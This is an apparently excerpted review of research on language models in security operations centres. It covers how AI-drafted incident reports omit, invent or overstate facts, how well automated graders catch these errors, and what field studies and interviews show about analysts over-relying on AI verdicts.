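Guidelines and practitioners broadly agree on what a report should contain. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) selected 13 public guidelines and interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations about reports on security alerts. A good report covers the facts of the incident, its severity, the team's response, how the investigators know what they report, and what to do next.

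An engineer reading an incident report needs the list of affected servers, and a manager needs to know the severity and what to decide next. Auditors and lawyers may need to trace each conclusion back to its evidence months later.

The practitioners also asked for a clear conclusion at the top, stating whether the alert is real, how urgent it is and why. They wanted the assumptions and limits behind that conclusion too. These requests conflict, because the limits are the easiest part of a three-sentence summary to cut.

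A draft can mislead its readers in four ways:

- **Omission** leaves out something that matters, such as a second compromised server.
- **Invention** states something that the evidence doesn't contain.
- **Overstated certainty** presents a guess as a fact.
- **Premature framing** settles on a cause or a severity before the investigation has done so.

Some errors in an AI-written draft are easier for an editor to catch than others. An editor can look up an invented server name, but will notice a missing server only by already knowing about it or going back to the logs. Even an editor who carefully checks every sentence can miss a premature framing, because the facts may all be right while their selection and order suggest a cause that nobody has established.

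### Automatic summaries and assisted ones

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, by Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, is the most direct study of the problem. In experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents, they tested whether a language model, alone or with an analyst, could summarise an investigation for stakeholders, auditors and legal experts.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) report in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* that the fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model's help could take less effort and be more readable and consistent. This supports using a model as a drafting aid and counts against letting it publish by itself. It is weaker evidence that analysts' edits remove the errors, because a summary can become more readable and consistent while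 still missing details.

Six of the seven researchers work at Google, which had earlier published a more favourable result. Google (2024) reported on its security blog that it had shown its security teams 50 summaries by people and 50 by a model, without saying which were which. The teams rated the model's summaries 10% higher, and Google reported that they covered all the key points. Across 300 summaries, drafting with the model cut writing time by 51%.

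These results may conflict less than they seem to. Google used its best prompt, refined over three versions, and compared the output with summaries by both native and non-native English speakers, so part of the 10% may reflect smoother prose. The post also gives no count of factual errors. A reader who hasn't worked on the incident can judge whether a summary is clear and seems complete, but can't tell that it omits a server they don't know about.

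At Google, a button fills a text box with the model's proposed summary, which the person responsible must accept before it is published and can also edit or discard. Accepting takes one click, while a proper check means going back to the incident record, which uses up some of the time saved. The 51% is therefore a gain in drafting speed, and the post does not show how thoroughly people checked the summaries they accepted. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, a small group of experienced analysts could choose to use an AI assistant during the last four months. They reused its output in the closing report in more than 90% of the cases where they used it, which is beneficial only if the output was correct.

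### What models leave out

Omission is the best measured of the four problems, because researchers can compare a model's account with a known list of what the attacker did. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the logs with prepared queries, condenses the results and passes the most relevant pieces to a language model, which writes the findings. The researchers tested eight models on 17 malware infections with published solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 found an average of 94% of the expected answers per infection, DeepSeek V3 89% and the four OpenAI models between 64% and 69%.

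A second test was closer to report writing. In an exercise, attackers broke into a network run on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The models had to reconstruct 26 steps of the attack, which took place within 16 minutes. Cadet and colleagues told them to list each step separately with a timestamp, rather than write a narrative.

| Model | Steps found in the busiest five minutes (of 11) | Steps found in total (of 26) |
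|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 11 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9 | 21 |
| Cisco Foundation-Sec-8B | 8 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 12 |

Every step the models reported had happened. An editor who checked GPT-5-mini's account line by line would have found no mistakes, although it left out more than half of the attack. To catch an omission, the editor has to start from the logs and look for each event in the draft.

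The missing steps were important. The OpenAI models relied on the labels of intrusion alerts and under-reported the evidence about certificates and login tickets. The intruder had logged in as the administrator using a certificate obtained in that account's name. A team that read a report without that step might reset passwords but leave the certificate valid, whereas the defenders in the exercise revoked it.

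Cadet and colleagues attribute the gap between models to how well they combine evidence from different logs. Of the 129 questions about the malware infections, 42 had answers spread over several pieces of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 found 89% of those answers, and the OpenAI models found 47% to 53%. Model settings may also explain some of the gap. The OpenAI models took about two seconds per question, compared with 13 for Claude, so they may have done much less reasoning. The results therefore don't establish that one company's models are generally worse at this work.

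Some omissions occur because the model never receives the relevant logs. For one infection, the researchers skipped the search and gave the models as many raw log entries as would fit, starting with the earliest. The models received between 22 and 158 of the 3,694 entries, mostly records of harmless start-up activity. They still identified the infected computer but missed all of the attacker's servers. Even with the search in place, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 both missed one step of the Active Directory attack, which was absent from the search results. A draft should therefore state which logs it covers. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a second server goes unmentioned because the search found no sign of it or because nobody searched its logs.

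These scores probably overstate the system's performance. The researchers developed their search queries on the same kinds of attack they used for testing, and all the malware exercises have public solutions that may have been in the models' training data.

### Invented and misplaced facts

Models seem most likely to invent facts outright when the incident record is short. Google found that when the record was much shorter than the instructions, the model made up most of the summary and got key points wrong. Google therefore switched the feature off for records under 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, and let a person write the summary. ServiceNow's tool requires at least 50 words. Newer models may need less material, but a SOC can easily test this by asking its tool to summarise a few nearly empty tickets.

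A more common error may be to put a real fact in the wrong place. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, on 350 published reports about hacking groups, averaging about 3,000 words each. The models had to identify which group carried out the campaign, when it began, which software flaws the attackers exploited and how they got in.

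With the plainest prompt, the models found 87% to 90% of the exploited flaws, but only 67% to 72% of the flaws they listed were correct. They listed 35 to 43 incorrect flaws for every 100 the attackers used. GPT-4o did worse on the method of entry, finding 75 of every 100 real methods and adding about 66 wrong ones.

Mezzi and colleagues suggest that the models confuse relevant and irrelevant details. A long report on one campaign also mentions other groups, earlier attacks and flaws that the same attackers used elsewhere. The researchers don't count how many of the wrong answers came from such passages, but Google saw a similar problem with its own incident files. With early prompts, the model included irrelevant material from e-mail threads in the summary and had trouble identifying the latest update. Incident files contain many abandoned theories and outdated counts, so this kind of error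 could be common.

GPT-5.2 made a related mistake in one of Cadet and colleagues' malware cases. When asked for the attacker's control servers, it listed several addresses without ranking them, including some that belonged to Microsoft's ordinary cloud services. DeepSeek V3 named only the one confirmed server and rejected the others because there was too little evidence for them. If an engineer blocks every address on GPT-5.2's list, some of their company's legitimate services may stop working.

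Mezzi and colleagues' figures are a reason for caution with long documents, but not an estimate of how current tools perform. The models are two years old, the study had no human comparison group, and published threat reports differ from a company's own incident file. The researchers' claim that the models are inconsistent also needs qualifying, because when they repeated the extraction ten times, the confidence intervals for the models' average scores were at most two percentage points wide. Individual answers can still change while the average stays the same, so a team could get a different flaw to repair on the second run.

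### Guesses that become facts

During an investigation, analysts' notes include hypotheses, such as "possibly a stolen password", that colleagues may later rule out. Google noticed that, with its second prompt, the model tended to draw conclusions from these hypotheses. After adding two good human-written summaries as examples, Google reported that the drafts contained almost no invented material.

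Having the model mark how sure it is of each statement would be a useful safeguard only if its confidence matched its accuracy. Mezzi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal confidence in its answers with how often they were right. They reported the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two. The error is zero if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. GPT-4o's error was 0.16 for the name of the hacking group, 0.25 for the campaign and 0.28 for the exploited flaws.

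The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the campaign figures suggest that the model was overconfident. GPT-4o identified 72% of campaigns correctly, and a model that was about 97% sure of every answer would show a gap of 0.25. Extra training on similar reports raised the gap for campaigns to 0.48, so a team that tunes a model on its old reports should recheck any confidence figures it displays.

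The wording of a summary matters because a manager reading two paragraphs about an incident usually has no other indication of doubt. Tariq and colleagues found that people accepted a chatbot's suggestions more readily when it sounded certain, even though they had the e-mail or network traffic in front of them.

### "Confirmed data theft" or "unusual transfer"

An invented case illustrates how much the opening line can matter. The logs contain these facts:

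- At 02:14, an accounts employee's login reached the file server from an address it had never used.
- Between 02:20 and 02:51, the server sent 6 GB to a commercial cloud storage service.
- The logs don't record which files it sent.
- The company's backup contractor uses the same storage service, and nobody has yet reached the contractor or the employee.

One draft begins, "Confirmed data theft: an attacker used a stolen password to copy 6 GB from the file server." Another begins, "Unusual transfer, cause unknown: the file server sent 6 GB to a cloud service overnight."

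| Reader | "Confirmed data theft" | "Unusual transfer, cause unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Disconnects the server and hires outside investigators | Leaves it for the weekly review |
| Lawyer | Starts drafting notices to customers | Does nothing yet |
| Analyst on the next shift | Looks for how the attacker got the password | Asks the contractor about backups |

The first draft presents a plausible theory as a finding and discourages anyone from calling the contractor. The second is literally true, but it leaves out the strange login, which is the main reason to worry.

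Both drafts also fail to separate decisions that need different amounts of evidence. Suppose the facts make theft 20% likely. The earlier formula, F / (F + M), gives each decision its own threshold. If leaving the server connected during a real theft would do 49 times as much harm as disconnecting it needlessly, the threshold for disconnecting is 2%. If wrongly telling customers about a theft is as harmful as telling them late, the threshold for notifying them is 50%. At 20%, the company should disconnect the server but wait to notify customers. The first draft could lead it to disconnect the server and notify customers immediately, while the second could lead it to do neither.

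A better opening, only a little longer, would give each reader what they need: "The file server sent 6 GB to a cloud service shortly after an unfamiliar login. Theft is possible but unconfirmed. We have not yet ruled out a scheduled backup."

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the way an AI draft first frames a security incident changes an analyst's conclusion or a manager's response. The closest evidence comes from Bono's phishing trial, where analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict on an attack missed it more often than analysts without AI, though the verdict may not be the only cause. An opening line such as "routine backup traffic" works much like a verdict, so it could plausibly influence readers in a similar way.

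The effect may be smaller when an analyst has already spent two hours on an incident before requesting a draft, because they have formed a view and can recognise a draft that contradicts it. It may be larger when the analyst requests the draft first and investigates afterwards, since neither they nor the manager has an earlier view to compare it with. The ticket's framing may also influence the summary. Feng and colleagues' models rated flaws too highly when reports emphasised what an attacker might do, and an alert titled "Possible data exfiltration" could similarly lead a model to overstate an incident.

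The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give analysts identical logs and randomly assign them a draft with an alarming opening, a draft with a cautious one, or no draft at all, then compare the severity, cause and open questions in the final reports. They could also give those reports to managers who had not seen the logs and record what the managers ordered. Until someone does this, it would be sensible for analysts to write down the cause, the severity and the main uncertainty before the model drafts anything.

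### Whether a model can grade the report

Okada and colleagues wanted models to review reports because review takes a lot of experienced people's time. In their SOC, a manager spends more than half an hour on average giving feedback on one report. They turned their guidelines and interviews into a checklist and compared two automated graders. The plain grader scores a report against each checklist item. Their own system, MESSALA, also breaks each item into questions specific to the report, then combines both assessments.

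They first compared the scores with those of experienced practitioners, using 755 checklist ratings from 50 reports. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, the correlation with the experts' scores was 0.63 for the plain grader and 0.64 for MESSALA (where 1 would be perfect agreement). The main difference was that the plain grader tended to score too generously. Its typical error was 1.27 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.88 for MESSALA.

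In a second test, which bears more directly on misleading drafts, the researchers damaged good reports in ways that practitioners complain about. In some, they overstated the certainty by keeping the conclusion, removing the reasoning and stating the result more firmly than the remaining text could justify. The plain grader's comments clearly identified the defect in 16 of the 44 damaged reports, partly identified it in 15 and missed it in 13. MESSALA clearly identified the defect in 29, partly identified it in nine and missed it in six.

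The plain grader judged one report's explanation sufficient because it covered the expected topics. The report mentioned the devices involved and their known flaws, but concluded that the alert was harmless without explaining what had triggered it. Another report described traffic that could have been an attack on a known flaw, but dismissed it because the company routinely used that kind of traffic. This is premature framing towards a harmless explanation, and the plain grader identified only part of the problem. A fluent AI draft that mentions every expected topic could easily pass such a review.

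Three practitioners found MESSALA's comments more specific and useful than the plain grader's but rated them slightly lower for accuracy, and one complained that they overemphasised minor issues. A language model that rated the same two graders put MESSALA ahead on accuracy too. Three people are too few to establish which rating was right, but teams that use one model to evaluate another should be aware that the model and the practitioners disagreed about accuracy.

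Automated graders therefore detect some of the weaknesses that analysts care about, especially when they use detailed questions, but they read only the report, not the logs. If a draft includes an invented login or omits a server, and the rest of the text is consistent with the error, the grader cannot detect it. The researchers also removed reasoning and context rather than adding false facts, so the 29 in 44 figure does not show how many factual errors a grader would catch. All 40 real reports in the first test were about alerts judged harmless, so agreement with experts on reports of serious attacks is untested.

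With the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini, MESSALA reviewed a typical report in just over three minutes for about four US cents. At that price, a SOC could run it on every draft to find missing reasons and vague next steps. The manager could then spend the half hour comparing the report with the logs, starting with the list of affected systems and any sentence containing "confirmed".

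## Field studies of AI assistants in working security centres

Nobody in a working SOC knows in advance which AI outputs are wrong, so field researchers mostly record what analysts ask for, copy and change. An experimenter can instead plant a wrong verdict and count who accepts it, as Bono did in his phishing trial. The field records cover real alerts over several months, but they are much better evidence of how analysts use AI than of whether the analysts reached the right conclusions.

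### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems around the clock, and had volunteered for the pilot. They used GPT-4 in a browser window, and it could not access the internet or the SOC's own systems. Analysts had to type or paste in any data they wanted it to use, and company policy barred them from entering confidential data.

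About 31% of the queries concerned commands, typically "what does this do?" Another 22% were requests to write or edit text, often as short as "make this better", and 11% concerned code, scripts and search patterns. Two-fifths of the queries stood alone, and three-quarters of the conversations with more than one query had only two or three.

Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first months to more than 30 a day in early 2024, which is still modest for a team of that size. One analyst sent roughly 600 queries, while the researchers classed 34 of the 45 analysts as light users.

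About 4% of the queries, or some 120, asked for a verdict, such as "is it malicious?" Of the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for one, and those came from seven people. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to understand evidence and made the decisions themselves. They recommend that tools show evidence by default and leave out the verdict.

The 4% figure is weaker support for this conclusion than it seems. The model couldn't search the logs, and analysts couldn't paste in confidential details, so the model often lacked the context to give a useful verdict. Analysts might ask for verdicts far more often if the tool could investigate alerts itself.

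Analysts also received judgements they hadn't requested. The researchers noticed that replies about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risks and suggested what to do next. If an analyst asks only what a PowerShell command does, and the model wrongly replies that it installs a routine software update, the analyst still makes the final decision but bases it on a false description.

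A log of queries can't show what the analyst does after the model replies. The analyst might close the alert, look the command up elsewhere or ignore the reply, and the log could end at the same point each time. To measure over-reliance, researchers would need to know whether each reply was right, what else the analyst checked and how the alert turned out. Singh and colleagues categorised the analysts' questions but not the model's replies, and had no data on accuracy or outcomes.

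The log contains a few errors that analysts seem to have noticed. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, and another after it refused a request. Two others met apparent errors and kept using it for months. Errors that nobody noticed would leave no such trace. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the work, says in its announcement *AI cybersecurity study* that the next phase will cover two years of data and compare the logs with analysts' own accounts. That should explain more of their behaviour, although analysts can't report mistakes they never discovered.

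### An assistant that investigates and drafts

The university study by Banstola and colleagues comes closer to observing reliance, because it compares what an AI system drafted with what the analyst filed. Two doctoral students worked as tier 1 analysts during 14 months of fieldwork and used what they learned about the job to build an assistant, the Companion. Other analysts could use it during the last four months.

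When an analyst loads a ticket, the Companion follows the steps a person would take. It looks up the outside address in threat intelligence services, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, and checks network records to identify the device and its owner. After each result, the language model selects the next lookup. It then drafts a report with a verdict, the evidence and a recommended action. It can read the SOC's systems but can't change them or close a ticket.

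The published data cover 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Six analysts used the Companion, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The SOC's managers chose only experienced people to reduce the chance that wrong information would go unnoticed, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the Companion. The results therefore provide little evidence about novices or about alerts that analysts considered too unusual for the tool.

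At first hardly anyone used the Companion. It reported its lookups as text, and analysts wouldn't rely on the results even when they were correct. One repeated the queries by hand. After the researchers added screenshots of the pages the Companion had consulted, use rose from about 1% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four. Growing familiarity and a later change to the report layout may also have contributed, but the analysts had said they always attached such screenshots to their own reports, which suggests that the screenshots mattered.

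A screenshot proves that a lookup result wasn't invented, but not that the lookup was relevant. In one ticket, the alert's reference notes linked to a known sample of password-stealing malware as background. The Companion looked the sample up and reported it as though it were on the computer under investigation, although nothing connected the two. A genuine screenshot could have accompanied that mistake. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

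Analysts tended to accept a draft almost whole or write their own. They filed the text word for word on 35 tickets, used part of it on 63 and discarded it on 10. They sent the Companion a further message on only 17 tickets, and restarted the investigation in a new conversation on 14. They also did some checking outside the tool, filling gaps in the evidence by hand on 12 tickets and adding their own screenshots on 51.

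### Which verdicts the analysts changed

The counts that Banstola and colleagues publish are enough to reconstruct how each draft verdict fared:

| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts changed a third of the verdicts and removed the recommended action from 34 reports. But 34 of their 36 verdict changes made the alert look less serious, and they never overruled a "benign" verdict or added an action that the Companion hadn't proposed.

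Any missed attack would be among those 38 benign tickets. All 38 verdicts may have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But if these analysts accepted wrong "benign" verdicts as often as those in the phishing trial, they would have had a 46% chance of accepting a single wrong verdict, and a 21% chance of accepting both if there were two. The record is therefore consistent with zero, one or two missed attacks. An independent analyst could find out by reinvestigating all 38 tickets, which would take less than ten hours at 15 minutes each.

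Many of the other changes reflect knowledge that the Companion lacked. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from the same rule, which detects a kind of Cloudflare tunnel that gives outsiders a route to a device. Such tunnels might be alarming on a company network, but the analysts knew that students at this university often set them up on their own machines. This knowledge was useful, although it would also lead the analysts to dismiss an attacker who used the same kind of tunnel.

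On about a quarter of all tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty before filing the report. Deleting it may be right when the analyst has resolved the question, but a later reader can't tell whether that happened unless the report also gives the reason.

Banstola and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that an analyst caught an invented web address by asking the Companion where it had come from. It was the only fabrication they recorded in the 108 tickets. This suggests that the system rarely invented information outright and that at least one analyst was paying attention, but it doesn't establish how often analysts noticed subtler errors, such as a missing search or a wrong inference from real evidence.

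The researchers also argue that analysts trusted the Companion more when they could shape its behaviour. Measured by shared wording, analysts who had written their own instructions kept a median of 98% of the draft, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Part of that difference is to be expected, because a draft in the analyst's preferred layout needs less rewriting. Personal instructions may make the Companion a weaker check on the analyst's work. If an analyst habitually skips a log source and tells the tool to follow the same routine, the tool will skip it too, and the investigation will miss whatever that log contains.

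### Time saved, and the missing measure of quality

The three main users closed tickets in a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes with the Companion. Before the deployment, the first had estimated 10 to 20 minutes for a ticket by hand, and the second about 15. The third had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so this analyst may have saved time, lost time or chosen harder tickets. All three said afterwards that the tool was faster, and Banstola and colleagues put the time saving at 30% to 50%.

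The estimate is plausible, but its baseline is poor because the SOC had no timings for manual work, so the comparison depends on memory. However, the measured times include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower than it was.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, adds a little evidence from a small test of eight tickets, each timed with and without the assistant. The total fell from about 105 minutes to 68 with the assistant. Each person handled the same ticket twice, which made the second attempt easier, but first attempts alone show a similar result, averaging 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the assistant. Those averages come from four tickets each, and the people working on them had built the tool. The paper also appears to describe an earlier phase of the same project, with the same tool name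 and lead researchers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The workshop paper also describes an error that a longer check corrected. An alert warned of an attempted attack on a database, using a function called "REVERSE" to hide a command. The assistant relied on the alert's label and the sender's bad reputation, declared the traffic malicious and recommended disconnecting the server. When the analyst told it to read the actual traffic, it found a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name.

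Neither paper measures whether the assistant improved the quality of triage. One analyst said the time saved allowed more thorough investigation. The same analyst later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That could reflect calibrated trust in a useful tool or growing over-reliance, and only an independent check of the analyst's decisions could show which.

### A separate deployment in a company

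Some of the same senior researchers took part in a separate field study. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) worked with 18 people in the security teams of a multinational company between July and November 2025. A workshop paper, *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, evidently covers the same deployment, so these four papers describe two deployments in total.

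The company's analysts helped design three tools. One wrote search queries for the SIEM, one found computers that had stopped reporting to the security software, and one drafted explanations of what caused an incident. Hahn and colleagues report that analysts treated the outputs as provisional. They considered whether a result was easy to inspect, whether the tool was consistent, and whether checking its output took more time than the tool saved.

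The query tool shows why such checks matter. Its first version couldn't read the details of an alert, so it sometimes filled a query with generic or invented values. A search for an invented address will probably find nothing, and an analyst could mistake that for evidence that nothing happened. The agents tested by Tsegai and colleagues often made this mistake. Analysts used the tool more after the researchers let them supply the relevant logs and added examples from the analysts' daily work.

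A new recruit reported regularly starting investigations with the incident tool, to find an approach and understand what caused the alert. This is a sensible way to learn a procedure, but it means the recruit reads the AI system's explanation before forming a view. The university restricted its Companion to experienced staff for fear that others would miss errors, whereas this company's recruit considered the tool good training for beginners. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show which approach was wiser.

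### Microsoft's evidence on speed

Microsoft's studies of live operations measure outcomes such as speed and provide less evidence about individual decisions. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, found that adopting generative AI was associated with a 30.13% fall in the average time a SOC took to resolve a security incident. The result held under several modelling choices.

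The researchers, all at Microsoft, don't claim that the AI caused the fall, because they observed live operations rather than running an experiment. Organisations that adopt a new tool may also have growing budgets, hire more staff or train them better, and any of these could speed up the work. The study dates from 2024, so it can't reflect the effect of later agents that investigate or close alerts, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

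Faster resolution is also an ambiguous measure of success, because wrongly closing an attack is quick. Suppose a SOC spends 6,000 minutes on 100 incidents, including five attacks that take four hours each. If an AI system leads analysts to close those five as harmless after ten minutes each, the total falls to 4,850 minutes. Average resolution time falls by 19%, but the SOC misses all five attacks.

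In a follow-up, *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) report that adoption was also associated with improvements in four other measures. One of these, the probability that a team reopens a security incident, bears more directly on mistakes. The researchers again warn that unmeasured differences between organisations prevent them from establishing the cause.

Fewer reopened incidents could mean that analysts closed them correctly the first time. It could also mean that fewer people discovered the mistakes. Ignoring incidents reopened for other reasons,

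P(reopened) = P(closed wrongly) × P(someone notices, given that it was closed wrongly)

The reopening rate is the probability that an incident is closed wrongly multiplied by the probability that the error is later caught, so halving either one halves the rate. An AI-written explanation that makes a wrong closure look convincing may reduce the chance of catching it, and the SOC will then appear to have improved even if it closes just as many incidents wrongly. Reopening rates are therefore useful only alongside an independent check of closed incidents.

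### Why missed attacks are hard to observe

Neither Singh and colleagues nor Banstola and colleagues report a SOC discovering an attack late because an AI tool had misjudged it. This is weak evidence that such delays are rare, because neither study could have detected them. The researchers saw what happened while analysts worked on an alert, and a missed attack might come to light months later.

To attribute a delay in finding an attack to an AI tool, an investigator would need the tool's original output, a record of what the analyst saw and did, and proof that the alert belonged to the attack. They would also have to show that the team would probably have found the attack sooner without the tool. A SOC may keep the closing note but not the draft or ranking behind it. If the AI system has changed since, rerunning the old alert may produce a different output.

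Poor ranking is even harder to trace than a wrong closure because an alert left far down the queue contains no decision that someone can later question. An investigator would have to reconstruct the whole queue to learn what pushed it there. The company also has little incentive to publish the result, which could embarrass it and its supplier or help someone sue them.

Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts is a practical way to find missed attacks only where attacks are fairly common. In the earlier phishing example, about one cleared e-mail in 37 was malicious, so a sample of a few hundred would reveal several misses. At the 0.01% base rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite, an AI system that missed 10% of attacks would leave about one attack in every 100,000 closed alerts. An analyst who spent a minute on each alert would need, on average, nearly 1,700 hours to find one.

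A SOC can learn more by adding staged attacks to the queue without telling the analysts which alerts they are. If the AI system and the analysts together dismiss 10 of 100 staged attacks, the team can estimate that they miss roughly 6% to 17% of attacks of that kind. It can also see whether the AI system ranked each missed attack too low or an analyst accepted a wrong verdict. The miss rate for real intruders may be higher, because the people who stage the attacks will mostly use methods they already know.

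## What analysts and managers report in interviews and surveys

Analysts can explain things that ticket records leave out, such as why they skipped a check or which outputs they no longer trust. This makes their accounts good evidence about habits, fears and working conditions. The accounts are poor evidence about error rates, because analysts can't describe attacks they missed and never found out about.

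*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports the most detailed interviews. Thurner, Jost and colleagues spoke to 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, for an average of 79 minutes each. They interviewed seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who attack their own organisation's systems to test them), and six SOC managers or chief information security officers (CISOs). All 25 had used language models, and most worked in Western Europe.

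### The risk that practitioners rated highest

Participants listed possible uses for language models, drew a flowchart of an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. They then rated five risks: over-reliance, invented information, bias, data leaks and declining model performance. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. Earlier studies of SOCs had mostly recorded complaints about false alarms. One CISO described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

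The researchers may have raised the rating by defining over-reliance as "excessive dependence" that may reduce "necessary" human oversight, which few people would call harmless. Participants also had little direct experience on which to base their ratings. A few admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output, but the paper describes no attack that a team missed as a result. The high rating shows that practitioners take over-reliance seriously, but it doesn't measure how often it happens.

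### Seven reasons to stop checking

Participants mostly blamed over-reliance on people and working conditions rather than on the technology. Thurner and colleagues sorted their explanations into seven factors:

| Factor | How it leads an analyst to accept a wrong output |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust suggestions more than senior staff do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
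| Normalisation | As trust grows, analysts drift into accepting outputs uncritically |
| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut through a heavy workload |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted analysts have less energy for critical thinking |
| Presentation bias | A coherent explanation sounds right even when it is wrong |
| Identification | Sharing a decision with an AI system makes analysts feel less accountable |

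Time pressure and fatigue can change within a shift, so the same analyst may check AI outputs carefully in the morning and hardly at all after ten hours. Familiarisation and normalisation develop much more slowly, so a single-session experiment like Bono's phishing trial can't detect them.

Experiments support some of these factors better than others. Tariq and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept confident suggestions, which fits presentation bias. The evidence on expertise is less clear: in Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found more of the malicious e-mails than more experienced analysts, but this doesn't show how often they accepted wrong verdicts. None of the security experiments described so far deliberately varied fatigue or accountability.

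A SOC manager gave the fullest account of normalisation. In this account, people begin to trust a language model after it works for them in their private lives. They then use it at work, where it also does well, and one day they skip the review because that is easier. They keep skipping it until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. The paper classes this as something practitioners anticipate, not something they have seen.

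The prediction is plausible because analysts who check less often find fewer errors, and so see less reason to check. Suppose an AI tool gives 1,000 verdicts a month and ten are wrong. Analysts who carefully check every verdict might find all ten errors. If they check 300, they will find about three, and if they check 100, about one. The tool will then appear to have become ten times as reliable. A SOC can detect this decline in checking if it records how many verdicts analysts check as well as how many errors they find. Many probably don't, since most SOCs have not made AI tools part of a defined workflow.

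### Rare attacks and broken English

Participants were much less interested in bias, and their ratings of it varied widely. Those who expected it to cause missed attacks took it more seriously. One engineer feared that a model used to prioritise alerts would favour frequent threats and overlook rarer, more sophisticated ones, but felt unable to do anything because the supplier controls the training data. Asked the same question, a CISO said that a technical system is not biased unless somebody builds the bias in.

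The engineer has the better argument, because a model can learn less about rare attacks without anyone intending it. Overall accuracy would barely show the problem. If one attack in 100 is of a rare kind, a model that catches 95% of the common attacks and none of the rare ones still catches about 94% of all attacks. To find the problem, a SOC would have to measure the catch rate for each kind of attack separately. No participant reported seeing this bias in practice.

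Some participants in Thurner and colleagues' study reported phishing detection that treated broken English or foreign-language patterns as signs of an attack, though the paper gives no figures for how often this happened. The clue has some value because some phishing e-mails contain clumsy English. But it also causes false alarms about e-mails from colleagues, customers and suppliers who write English as a second language, and an attacker can avoid it by having a language model write the e-mail.

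Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 cybersecurity professionals for *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (2025), asking about machine-learning tools in general rather than language models. One respondent similarly complained that a tool had flagged a VIP for phishing because of bad training data, and that "it caused chaos". Respondents also trusted severity scores less than they trusted tools that link related log entries. That caution seems sensible, given how often the models in Feng and colleagues' test overrated flaws.

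### What participants had seen and what they expected

Thurner and colleagues separate claims based on actual use from claims about what might happen. When a statement was unclear, the interviewer asked which it was. Many of the worries about over-reliance turn out to be predictions:

| Subject | Reported from experience | Expected or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | A few people did not always verify them | Teams will skip more reviews as trust grows |
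| Bias | Phishing tools flagged broken English | Alert ranking might neglect rare attacks |
| Use in detection and triage | One large company uses a model on "impossible travel" alerts | Models could search logs for anomalies on their own |
| Safeguards | Experienced colleagues cross-check outputs | A second model, awareness training and automated tests could catch errors |

Even the middle column needs some caution, because the paper's summary tables mark a finding as experience-based if at least one participant had experienced it. The paper's peer reviewers objected that this can make a problem look better grounded in practice than it is.

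Participants also recommended many safeguards that they didn't use. In almost every interview, somebody suggested retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Only one participant was using it. Many also proposed training models on their own security data, but none had done so, because they lacked the data, money or expertise. They recommended running models on their own machines to prevent leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services in their SOCs. One CISO said employees had forwarded data to their private e-mail accounts to paste it into ChatGPT.

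That leaves human review as the main safeguard in practice, and the seven factors all describe ways it weakens. Some participants argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought models were most useful to junior staff. If both are right, the people who gain most from the tool are also the least able to check its output. Many participants wanted models to give reasons and sources, but one analyst warned that the citations aren't always reliable, and an engineer had noticed that model output can be persuasive even when it is wrong.

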